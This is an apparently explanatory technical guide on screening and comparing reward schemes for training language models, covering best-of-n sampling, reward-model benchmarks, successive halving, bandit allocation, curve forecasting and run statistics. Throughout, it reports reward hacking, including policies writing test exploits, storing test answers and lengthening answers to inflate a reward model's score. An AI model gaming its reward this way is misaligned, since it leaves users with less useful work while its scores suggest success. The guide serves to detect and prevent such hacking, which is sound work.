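Best-of-n sampling imitates training without changing the model. The starting model writes n answers to each request, the candidate reward scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer. A held-out check on the kept answers shows whether selecting for this reward improves the intended outcome. Sampling 16 answers to each of 500 requests produces 8,000 answers, about as many as ten training steps in Khatri and colleagues' runs. The developer can reuse these answers to test every candidate reward.

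The method also finds exploits efficiently. In the earlier example, about eight of the 500 winners would be exploits, and sorting the winners by reward would put those eight at the top. Someone reading 500 single samples instead would more often than not find no exploits.

But best-of-n applies only weak selection pressure. If an answer with probability p outscores all others, it is selected with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n times p. Sixteen samples can therefore raise the exploit's frequency from 0.1% to at most 1.6%. Matching the 13% predicted for β = 0.1 takes about 140 samples per request, and matching the 96% predicted for β = 0.05 takes about 3,100. A good result at n = 16 is therefore weak evidence of how a long run with a small penalty will turn out.

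Guided decoding applies the reward while the model is still writing. At each token, the software raises the probability of continuations that seem likely to end in a high reward, to approximate the exponential formula. Wang and colleagues observed reward hacking under such methods too, so these methods can expose some exploits before any training. But they need to forecast the final reward from an unfinished answer, since half a program, for example, cannot pass a test suite. Errors in the forecast would add new exploits.

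Decoding-time realignment, from a 2024 paper of that name by Liu and colleagues, starts from one trained policy and estimates what training with a different β would have produced. The formula shows why this is possible. If π was trained with penalty β, the ideal policy for penalty β/λ is proportional to

π₀(y) · [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]^λ

In the running example, a policy trained at β = 0.1 writes the exploit 13% of the time. Setting λ to 2 raises this to 96%, the rate for β = 0.05, without a second run, so the method can reduce the number of runs needed to tune the penalty. The calculation is exact for whole answers, but software has to apply it token by token, which is an approximation. The method needs one completed run, and it can predict the effect of changing β but not of changing the reward.

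### Where training departs from the forecast

All of these methods rely on what the starting model already does. If an exploit has a base frequency of one in a billion, no sample of practical size will contain it. But if, for illustration, the exploit earns a reward of 1.5 and everything else earns 1.0, the formula still gives it a share of almost 99% once β falls to 0.02. Real training may never reach that share, because it can only reinforce what the policy writes. It may also reach it sooner, because the policy changes at every step and can arrive at the exploit through intermediate behaviours, each slightly better rewarded than the last.

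Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed the first possibility in a simplified setting with one request, exact updates and no KL penalty. They proved that wrong rewards on sufficiently rare outputs hardly change the policy within a fixed amount of training, but the threshold for "sufficiently rare" falls exponentially as that amount grows. In an illustrative case where training time and the features that describe each output are both of size 1, a reward error of 0.5 is guaranteed to move the policy by at most one percentage point only if the affected outputs start with a probability below about two in a million. With ten times as much training, the threshold is far too low to measure. The result is compatible with the exponential formula, which describes the end point of penalised training, not how long training takes to reach it.

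Training can also stall on the way to a good policy. One simulation gave a reward of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. When the mediocre output was much more common at the start, the policy moved almost all its probability there and stayed for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre output −1 helped, because the policy then went straight to the best one.

Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if both were met. When the starting model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring taught both. When the constraints were about equally hard at first, both schemes tended to work. The researchers also found cases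 with a large initial difference where partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing scoring failed. The coding assistant's developer can measure how often the starting model passes each test before choosing a scheme, but a wide spread in those rates is only a warning that partial credit may fail.

### Reward-model benchmarks

Published benchmarks can be used to screen learned reward models. A typical benchmark gives the reward model several answers to each question and counts how often it scores the right one highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 questions, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The paper compares reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two later uses. For one of these, best-of-16 sampling, the correlation across 113 reward models was 0.87.

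The benchmark was much less informative about training. The researchers trained one starting model with 17 reward models. The reward models that scored worst on the benchmark produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies, particularly those built from a different line of models than the policy. The study reports the best checkpoint of each policy over several settings. This hides any decline late in training, so the differences between these reward models may be larger than reported.

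*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the gap between the two uses. Best-of-n depends only on which answer scores highest, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is ideal for it. Training depends on how far apart the scores are, and a reward model can rank 16 answers perfectly but score them almost alike. The researchers proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long.

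They tested the idea on a model of 2.8 billion parameters, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, yet training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, variance predicted the gain in true reward far better than accuracy did. The negative correlations between accuracy and that gain do not generalise, as the researchers acknowledge, because there were only six reward models and one was built to make this point. A second experiment showed that variance alone is not enough either. The publicly available reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and its policies gained the most measured reward but not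 the most true reward.

More recent studies have found weak correlations without an artificial reward model. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models three times with each of 13 reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks for reward models meant to reflect individual users' tastes. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a justification before they judge, and found that a score that also checks the justification predicts much better than one based on the verdict alone. The table mixes Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves, with Spearman's, which compares only their order.

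| Study | What the screen measured | Correlation with the trained policy's results |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on the starting model's own answers | −0.28 (Pearson) |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 (Pearson) |
| Razin and colleagues | Variance of the rewards | 0.83 (Pearson) |
| Shang and colleagues | Ranking accuracy, in four versions | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (Spearman) |
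| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own benchmark | 0.37 (Spearman) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Two other benchmarks | 0.03 and 0.14 (Spearman) |
| *R-Align* | Correct verdicts, on three benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 (Pearson) |
| *R-Align* | Correct verdicts and justifications, on one benchmark | 0.95 (Pearson) |

With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the results of Shang and colleagues are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The 0.95 is impressive but comes from the paper that proposed the measure, so it needs an independent test.

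Benchmarks also don't show which weakness in a reward model a policy will exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a policy that raised its reward from a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. A higher benchmark score did not necessarily bring better results on a test of difficult chat requests, and the report attributes the difference more to such weaknesses than to benchmark scores. A developer can look for this weakness without training a policy by checking whether the highest-scoring answers in best-of-n sampling are longer than average.

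### What a screen can reject

A scheme should be rejected or repaired if it scores a known exploit above the best honest output, or if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the starting model writes. Misranking two poor outputs is a weaker reason to do either, since Shang and colleagues found that such errors often do no harm. A scheme that duplicates another candidate can also be dropped. A low benchmark score is a reason to examine a reward model more closely, but small differences between good scores should not decide which model is used for training.

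No screen can certify a scheme, because an exploit too rare to appear in the sample can still become common after training. If 500 answers from the starting model contain no exploit, its frequency could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If the exploit earns a reward of 1.5, other answers earn 1.0, and β is 0.1, the formula gives a predicted share of 47% after training. To be confident that the predicted share stays below 5%, the developer would need about 8,500 answers with no exploit. At β = 0.05, the developer would need about 1.25 million. Both numbers assume that the exploit earns no more than 1.5.

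## Dividing a small training budget among candidates

After screening out the obvious failures, the developer has to train policies to compare the remaining schemes. The simplest plan is equal allocation, which gives every scheme the same number of full training runs. It requires no assumptions about how policies improve during training. With three candidates, a more complex plan gains little, since stopping the worst one halfway saves only half a run. With eight, equal allocation uses most of the budget on schemes that the developer will reject.

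The alternatives stop weak candidates early, which requires a score for comparing unfinished policies. The training rewards can't provide it, because different schemes can give the same policy different rewards. For example, a policy that passes every test on 60% of tasks and three quarters of the tests on the rest earns 0.6 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.9 under partial credit. The developer should instead score every policy the same way on one common set of tasks. Because those results influence the choice of scheme, the developer needs separate held-out tasks to judge the final policy.

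### Successive halving

Successive halving trains every candidate for a short time, drops the worse half, trains the rest further, and repeats. An illustrative schedule for eight schemes looks like this:

| Schemes still in training | Part of the run | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Start to one quarter | 2 |
| 4 | One quarter to one half | 1 |
| 2 | One half to the end | 1 |

The schedule takes as much compute as four full runs, compared with eight for equal allocation. The developer can use the other four to train each finalist with two new seeds, which gives three complete runs of each of two schemes instead of one run of each of eight. The new runs also give a fairer comparison than the finalists' first runs, which may have survived the cuts partly by luck.

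The saving depends on continuing a stopped run from where it left off, so the developer has to store the full state of training at each cut. Many training procedures shrink the updates as a run proceeds, so the short runs must follow the timetable of a full run, or they will show how a different, shorter procedure performs. With enough processors for eight simultaneous runs, equal allocation finishes in the time of one run, while successive halving takes one and a half times as long because the new seeds cannot start until the second cut. For a run like R1-Zero's, that adds about four days.

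### When learning curves cross

The schedule works only if the order of the candidates at a quarter of the run resembles their order at the end. Partial credit can easily break this assumption, because it gives a weak policy something to learn from at once. Suppose two of the eight schemes develop as follows (illustrative shares of tasks solved):

| Scheme | At one quarter | At one half | At the end |
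|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| All-or-nothing | 33% | 47% | 59% |

If four other schemes score more than 33% at the first cut, the schedule discards all-or-nothing scoring, which would have finished nine points ahead of partial credit. Extra seeds would not prevent this, because all-or-nothing scoring does produce the worse policy at that point. A later cut might prevent it. Training all eight schemes to half length and then continuing only the top two to full length uses the equivalent of five full runs, which leaves three for repeats. All-or-nothing scoring is then kept if only partial credit is ahead of it.

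Khatri and colleagues found such crossings in large runs. Smaller batches of problems sometimes looked better early but fell behind later, and allowing the model to write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a better result. These are settings of the learning procedure, not rewards. The one reward component on their list of common techniques, a length penalty, mainly changed how fast the policy improved, not where it levelled off. Curves that differ only in speed converge without crossing, so choosing between such schemes early does little harm.

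Reward hacking can also reverse an early lead. The policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge got worse after step 200, so anyone eliminating candidates at that step would have compared it with the others when it was performing best.

### Bandit allocation and ORSO

Successive halving sets in advance when candidates will be dropped, whereas a bandit method decides after every short stretch of training which policy to train next. The name comes from a gambler who has a limited number of pulls on several slot machines with unknown payouts, and must divide them between testing the machines and playing the one that seems best. Here, each pull trains one policy a little further. This problem is harder than the gambler's because each pull changes the policy, which makes its earlier results out of date.

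Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, applied this idea to simulated robots. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate rewards as computer code, and the software discards any that fail to run.
2. The software creates one untrained policy for each reward.
3. A selection rule picks one policy. That policy trains under its own reward for 1% of a full run, and the software then measures it with a fixed task reward, such as the robot's speed. This step repeats until the budget runs out.
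4. The software returns the policy with the highest task reward, together with the reward that produced it.

The selection rule that worked best is regret balancing, from a 2024 paper by Dann, Gentile and Pacchiano. The regret of a turn is the gap between the best achievable task reward and what the chosen policy earned. The rule uses an estimate d for each candidate and assumes that the candidate's total regret after n turns is at most d√n. It gives the next turn to the candidate with the smallest d√n, and it doubles a candidate's d if the results are too poor to be consistent with that bound. For example, suppose d is 1 for one candidate and 2 for another. Their values of d√n are equal when the better candidate has had four times as many turns, so it gets about 80 of every 100. The weaker one still gets about 20, so a slow starter has a chance to recover, which it would not have under successive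 halving.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on each candidate's regret, assuming that one candidate dominates throughout. After any number of turns, that candidate's total task reward must be at least as high as any other's, and its average must keep rising. Because the condition concerns running totals, the dominant candidate need not end with the best policy. In the crossing example, partial credit averages 46% over the whole run, compared with 44% for all-or-nothing scoring. Partial credit therefore meets the condition throughout the run, although it finishes nine points behind. Regret balancing would favour it and might exhaust the budget before all-or-nothing scoring overtook it.

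The experiments covered six tasks, with 4, 8 or 16 candidates and enough training for 5, 10 or 15 full runs. At the largest budget, ORSO achieved a 56% higher task reward than equal allocation. By estimated running time, ORSO on one GPU matched policies trained on expert-written rewards about as quickly as equal allocation did on up to eight GPUs. Two simpler rules were also substantially better than equal allocation. One tries every candidate and then commits to the leader, and the other follows the leader but occasionally picks a candidate at random. Much of the gain therefore comes from not finishing weak runs, whichever rule is used. The study did not test successive halving. With 48 and 96 candidates on one task, regret balancing consistently found a good reward, but the simpler rules depended more on luck.

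Turns this short would be impractical for a language model. Khatri and colleagues measured progress with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. In a 1,000-step run at their usual batch size, a turn of 1% would train the policy on 7,680 answers, and measuring it would then take another 16,000. A developer would have to use longer turns or a much smaller test. ORSO also depends on a good task reward, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to write for qualities such as a "nice" gait.

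### Bayesian optimisation of weights

Halving and bandit methods treat the candidates as unrelated. If the candidates differ only in a weight, such as the 0.2 that the third scheme for the coding assistant gives to readability, a run at one weight is also evidence about nearby weights. Bayesian optimisation uses this. It fits a statistical model to the completed runs, and for every weight the model predicts a score and an uncertainty, which is small near weights that the developer has tried and larger elsewhere. An acquisition function then chooses the next weight. A common choice is expected improvement,

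EI(w) = E[ max(0, f(w) − f_best) ]

where f(w) is the uncertain score at weight w and f_best is the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 63%. The model predicts 62.5% for a weight of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 62% for a weight of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 2 points (illustrative). For normally distributed predictions, the expected improvements are 0.2 and 0.4 points. The next run should therefore use 0.1, although its predicted score is lower, because it has more chance of a large gain. After that run, the model updates its predictions and the cycle repeats.

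Each cycle requires a training run, and the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of weights. Trying every combination of two values for each of the eight Lunar Lander weights would take 256 runs. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer, but still enough to estimate how the weights interact. It also relies on similar weights producing similar policies. In the hunger-and-thirst experiment by Singh and colleagues, only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped, and a few widely spaced trials could have missed it.

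*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with rewards written by a language model. The language model writes the components of the reward, and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights. The language model writes several rewards for the same task, and the software gives each component an uncertainty score, 1 minus the share of those rewards that contain a nearly identical component. A component that appears in six of eight rewards scores 0.25. The software then drops rewards whose components duplicate those of another reward, tunes the weights of the rest through a series of training runs, and prompts the language model to improve the components.

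The paper also recommends extra trials for rewards with uncertain components, because an unusual component may be a mistake or a good idea. Its pseudocode divides the number of trials by the uncertainty score, which would do the opposite, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the released code. Agreement among the eight rewards is also weak evidence of quality, because a language model can make the same mistake in all of them.

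Yang, Zhou and colleagues report better rewards and more efficient searches than earlier automated methods on 35 simulated robot tasks. Their reason for separating reward design from coefficient tuning has some independent support. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns when language models kept revising rewards, and suggests that the later revisions mostly adjusted coefficients, which a numerical optimiser could do instead.

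*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) tunes reward components separately, then recombines them. The paper reports better performance with fewer resources on 29 simulated tasks. Separate tuning avoids searching the many possible combinations, but it can miss interactions between components. For example, the best weight on a robot's speed depends on how strongly the reward discourages falling.

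Other work tries to avoid the search or run it more flexibly. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) uses the method of Yang, Zhou and colleagues as a baseline and calls it highly sample-efficient compared with Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards based on the policies they produce. It reports comparable performance on six new robot-hand tasks without any trial runs on them. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) replaces fixed search rules with a language-model agent and compares it with five rule-based methods at equal budgets of 72 or 128 rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches a tree of possible revisions, allowed 80 or 512. These budgets are modest for simulated robots, but 72 runs of a small language model, at 240 GPU-hours each, would take more than 17,000 GPU-hours.

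### Extrapolating a learning curve

A developer who could predict the rest of a learning curve would not have to judge candidates by their current scores. Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of problems solved with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [ 1 + (C_mid / C)^B ]

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the share of problems the policy solves after that much training. R₀ is the share it solves before training, and A is the plateau, the share it would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

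The crossing example came from this formula. Both schemes have R₀ = 0.2 and B = 2. Partial credit has A = 0.50 and C_mid = 0.1 full runs of compute, while all-or-nothing scoring has A = 0.65 and C_mid = 0.4 full runs. A developer who knew these four values for each scheme would keep all-or-nothing scoring despite its poor start.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the early part of each run and extending it. They extended it from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours for a model of 8 billion parameters, from 16,000 to 45,000 for a larger model, and from 8,000 to 16,000 in the comparisons of individual design choices. The later measurements lay close to the predictions. Three independent runs of the same recipe gave a margin of about ±0.02 on A, so a gap of two percentage points between the fitted plateaus of two schemes could be due to chance.

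These successful forecasts reached only two to three times as far as the data, while a forecast from a quarter of a run has to reach four times as far. The fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which did not follow the curve well. The predictions held for stable recipes, but some of the variants that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve cannot predict.

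When C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula is close to R₀ + (A − R₀)(C / C_mid)^B, so in a short run a high plateau with a late midpoint also looks much like a lower plateau with an earlier one. For example, the all-or-nothing scheme, with its plateau of 65%, would score 33% after a quarter of a run, and a hypothetical rival with a plateau of 90% and a midpoint of 0.5 would score 34%. Ordinary measurement error would make the two indistinguishable at the first cut, although by the end of the run they would score 59% and 76%.

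Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, met this problem when they trained small language models to solve chess puzzles. They describe the plateau as "weakly identified" over the range of computing available to them. Only the runs of their 20-million-parameter model contained enough information to fit the whole curve. For the main analysis they fitted a straight line instead, in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to the score. The line summarises the part of the curve they observed, but it has no plateau, so it cannot predict which scheme will level off first. Its slope also depends on where along the curve the measurements fall, because an S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

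This doesn't contradict the results of Khatri and colleagues, whose fits used much longer runs. A developer can check whether a run is long enough to estimate A by fitting the curve again without the last few measurements. If A changes a great deal, the run is too short.

### Small models as stand-ins

Training a smaller model is another way to reduce the compute each trial needs, but a small model may respond differently to the same change. Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision made little difference to their finished recipe at 8 billion parameters but improved results on the larger model. Developers who tested only the smaller model might have left it out.

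The best reward scheme for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. A small model that fails all 16 attempts at most problems may need partial credit to learn anything, while a larger one that solves a few of them may do better without it. The larger model may also write exploits that the small one never discovers.

In the chess experiments, policies improved faster under reinforcement learning if the model had first trained on more data, and this mattered more than the number of parameters. A smaller model used as a stand-in for the final one should therefore have had similar earlier training. Shen and colleagues used the same reward in all their runs, 1 for a completely correct solution and 0 otherwise. Their results help to predict how well different models will do under one reward, but not whether a small model would rank several rewards in the same order as a large one.

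### Forecasting from the first fifth of a run

A curve-fitting formula uses only the numbers on the curve. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could forecast better by also reading a run's settings, description and code. Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real training runs. Forecasters saw the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of a forecast's error to the error of assuming that the curve stays at its last observed value. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that only matches the no-change assumption scores 0.

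| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the wider community | 0.31 | 0.07 |

For reinforcement learning, the best language model's typical error was 57% of the error from assuming no change. About a third of its lead over the best curve fitter came from the description and code. Not every language model did well on reinforcement learning, and one scored −0.15 despite doing well on fine-tuning runs.

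None of the methods gave a reliable warning of failing runs. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. Shortly before a failure, with 2% of the budget to go, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a limit of one false alarm per five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41% of the failures. A threshold on the KL divergence did better, but it used the same quantity that had defined 38 of the 100 failures.

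Showing a language model the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database cut its forecasting error on pretraining and fine-tuning loss curves by 39%, while letting models run code and search the literature added little. This is a reason to keep detailed records of every run, including abandoned ones. The 39% figure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where smaller models trained on public runs did no better than a forecast of no change.

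The researchers also replayed old experiments to test whether forecasts would have reduced computing. They stopped every run at 20% and continued only the m most promising out of n, which uses 0.2 + 0.8 m/n of the computing needed to finish all n. Continuing two of eight candidates, for example, takes as much computing as 3.2 full runs. On pretraining experiments, continuing only the run that one language model ranked first gave nearly the best result available, with 34% to 43% less computing than a rule that kept the current leaders. On reinforcement learning experiments, the forecasts were no better than that rule. Based on the evidence so far, a developer comparing rewards has no reason to replace successive halving's simple ranking with a language model's forecast.

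### Forecasting the reward and forecasting the outcome

Even an exact forecast of the reward can lead to the wrong choice. If the coding assistant learns to store the answers to its tests, its reward may rise along a smooth, predictable curve while its programs become less useful. Khatri and colleagues forecast the share of problems solved in a set held out from the training collection, so their forecasts apply to problems of the same kind as those used in training. In their runs with small batches, that share kept improving after progress on other benchmarks had stalled.

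The developer should therefore save copies of each policy during training, score them on the common set of tasks, and base both the cuts and any extrapolation on those scores. The curve of these scores will be noisier than the reward curve, and with only 200 tasks an early trend may be too faint to extrapolate. Scores from the first fifth of training may also show no sign of an exploit that the policy discovers halfway through.

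## Judging differences between a few runs

Once the developer has used up the training budget, each remaining reward scheme has a few trained policies, each with a score. The gap between two schemes' scores comes partly from their rewards and partly from chance variation between training runs and between test questions.

### Test questions and training runs

Suppose n policies, trained under one scheme with different seeds, all answer the same m test questions. The variance of their average score, which is the square of its standard error, is then roughly

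σ_run² / n + σ_q² / m

where σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_q the standard deviation between questions. A policy that solves 62% of tasks, and solves the same ones every time, has a σ_q of 49 points. If σ_run is 3 points, one run tested on 200 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points. With 2,000 tasks it falls to 3.2, and no number of tasks brings it below 3. Four runs tested on 2,000 tasks bring it down to 1.9 (illustrative numbers). When two schemes face the same tasks, some of the variation between questions cancels, because both schemes' policies fail on the hardest ones. The variation between runs does not cancel.

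A thorough test of one policy can therefore give a precise result that the next run contradicts. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies under two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each, and measured how strongly the policies' behaviour depended on their reasoning. Under the accuracy reward, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, but their signs differed. The faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Its average was higher, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two rewards, calculated as in the worked comparison below, runs from about −0.15 to 0.27.

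Repeated tests of a policy do not replace repeated training runs. Testing each of three policies ten times gives 30 scores but only three independent training results, and treating the 30 scores as independent makes the confidence interval far too narrow. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) correctly averages the three test episodes of each run first, then computes the uncertainty from the ten run averages.

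The word "seed" can be confusing because software also uses one when a finished model writes its answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only this evaluation seed. The standard deviations of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME'24, which has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The researchers recommend at least ten evaluations on tests of that size. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points, so a developer should test every policy on the same machines with the same software.

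They then retested published models. A small model called R1-Distill scored 28.7% on AIME'24, averaged over ten evaluations. Other researchers had trained three versions of it further with reinforcement learning and reported large gains, but in the retest these scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. A fourth version, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% and also beat R1-Distill on other tests. So this particular policy is better than its starting model, but we can't tell from that result how a second run of the same recipe would turn out.

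Very consistent evaluation results can also mislead. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tested one model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The model always chose its most probable token, so changing the seed had little effect. The paper warns against using these figures to compare models, because they leave out the variation between questions.

### A worked comparison

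Suppose three runs of scheme A score 62, 66 and 70, and three runs of scheme B score 58, 61 and 64. The averages are 66 and 61, so A leads by 5 points. Welch's method takes four steps to calculate an interval for the true difference, and it allows the two schemes to have different spreads.

1. Find each scheme's variance. A's scores differ from their average by −4, 0 and 4. The squares add up to 32, and dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 16. The same calculation for B gives 9.
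2. Find the standard error of the difference: √(16/3 + 9/3) = 2.9 points.
3. Find the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the runs contain about their own spread: (16/3 + 9/3)² / [ (16/3)²/2 + (9/3)²/2 ] = 3.7.
4. Look up the multiplier for a 95% interval in the t distribution. With 3.7 degrees of freedom it is about 2.9, compared with 1.96 if the developer knew the spreads exactly.

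The interval is 5 ± 2.9 × 2.9, or from about −3 to 13. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, intervals calculated this way contain the true difference about 95% of the time. These six runs are compatible with a large advantage for A and with a small one for B. They don't show that the schemes are equally good, and a developer who had to choose today should still pick A. If the averages and spreads stayed the same, six runs of each scheme would make the interval exclude zero.

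Using the same three seeds for both schemes can narrow the interval. If the scores above are in seed order, A leads by 4, 5 and 6 points, and the interval from these differences runs from 2.5 to 7.5. If B's scores were in reverse order, the differences would be −2, 5 and 12, and the interval would run from −12 to 22. Pairing only helps if a shared seed makes the two schemes' scores rise and fall together. For language models, sharing seeds probably has little effect, since the two policies start writing different answers after the first few updates. The developer also has to decide whether to pair the runs before seeing the scores.

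Another common method, the bootstrap, draws new sets of runs at random from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, and records how much the difference varies. For these six scores it gives an interval from 0.3 to 9.7, which excludes zero and so makes the difference look more certain than it is. Redrawing from three scores never produces a score outside their range, so the method underestimates how far a fourth run might fall from the others.

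### How much repeated runs differ

Much of current practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small sets of these runs to see what researchers would have concluded from fewer runs. Most earlier papers on the benchmark had used three or five runs and reported only the median score over the games. Comparing algorithms reliably by median score took 50 to 100 runs, and one published comparison may have ranked two algorithms in the wrong order.

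Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals, usually from a bootstrap, though they found these too narrow with three runs. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and needs fewer runs than the median. It can mislead a developer who relies on it alone to compare rewards, because it drops the lowest quarter of scores, which may be the runs in which the reward failed. Plotting the whole distribution, as they recommend, keeps those runs visible.

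In measurements from 2026, the spread between runs varied from project to project. *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents with three seeds per variant. Its main method had standard deviations below 1.6 points on three benchmarks, and the two learning algorithms it compared ranked in the same order with every seed. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a small language model. Most standard deviations over three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 5.6 in mathematics and another 6.9 in programming. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained one mix of rewards twice, and the two runs differed by at most 2.1 points on every test except one, where they differed by 4.0. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance that ordinary error bars cover.

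The spread also depends on what the developer measures, so a few runs can be enough to compare two reward schemes on one measure but not on another. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the larger model solved 61.6% of problems when training used all the tests and 61.7% when it used only a subset. Yet across the seeds, training on the subset consistently produced more programs that exceeded their time or memory limits.

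### The winner's score is too high

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If eight schemes are equally good, each gets one run, and the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the highest score is on average 5.7 points above the true value, because the largest of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With a true value of 60%, the developer would typically announce a winner at about 66%, although it is no better than the other seven. Averaging three runs per scheme reduces the bias to 3.3 points.

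Noise can also hide a better scheme. If one of the eight schemes is 4 points better than the rest, it comes first only about 39% of the time with one run per scheme, and 63% with three.

Training the winner again with new seeds and estimating its performance from only those runs corrects the bias. Including the original score in the average would bring part of it back. The new runs measure how good the winner is but not whether a rejected scheme is better, so the runner-up should get new runs too, as in the successive-halving schedule of the previous section.

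Choosing a checkpoint creates the same bias. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers reported the highest score reached during training, while others reported the final score. In their experiments, switching between these rules changed the results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms. The developer should decide in advance how to pick the checkpoint, or pick the checkpoint on one set of tasks and measure its performance on another.

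### Failures that no run has shown

Averages say little about a failure that happens in only some runs, such as a policy that discovers an exploit. If a scheme fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three clean runs, the upper bound p on the failure rate is 63%, so a scheme that goes wrong in most of its runs could still look safe. Bringing the bound below 10% takes 29 clean runs, which few developers of language models can afford.

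More test questions do not help here, because they only show more precisely what these three policies do. A measure that changes by degrees can help, because it can reveal a problem before any run has failed outright. For example, if the developer counts how often each policy writes programs containing test inputs, a rise from 0.1% to 2% in one run is a warning. The next section covers such measures.

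### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Even a large, repeatable improvement may have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, under five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
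|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

When a coin toss sets the reward, every answer has the same expected reward, so the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty predicts no change from the starting model. Any consistent improvement must come from the rest of the training procedure or from how the researchers measured it.

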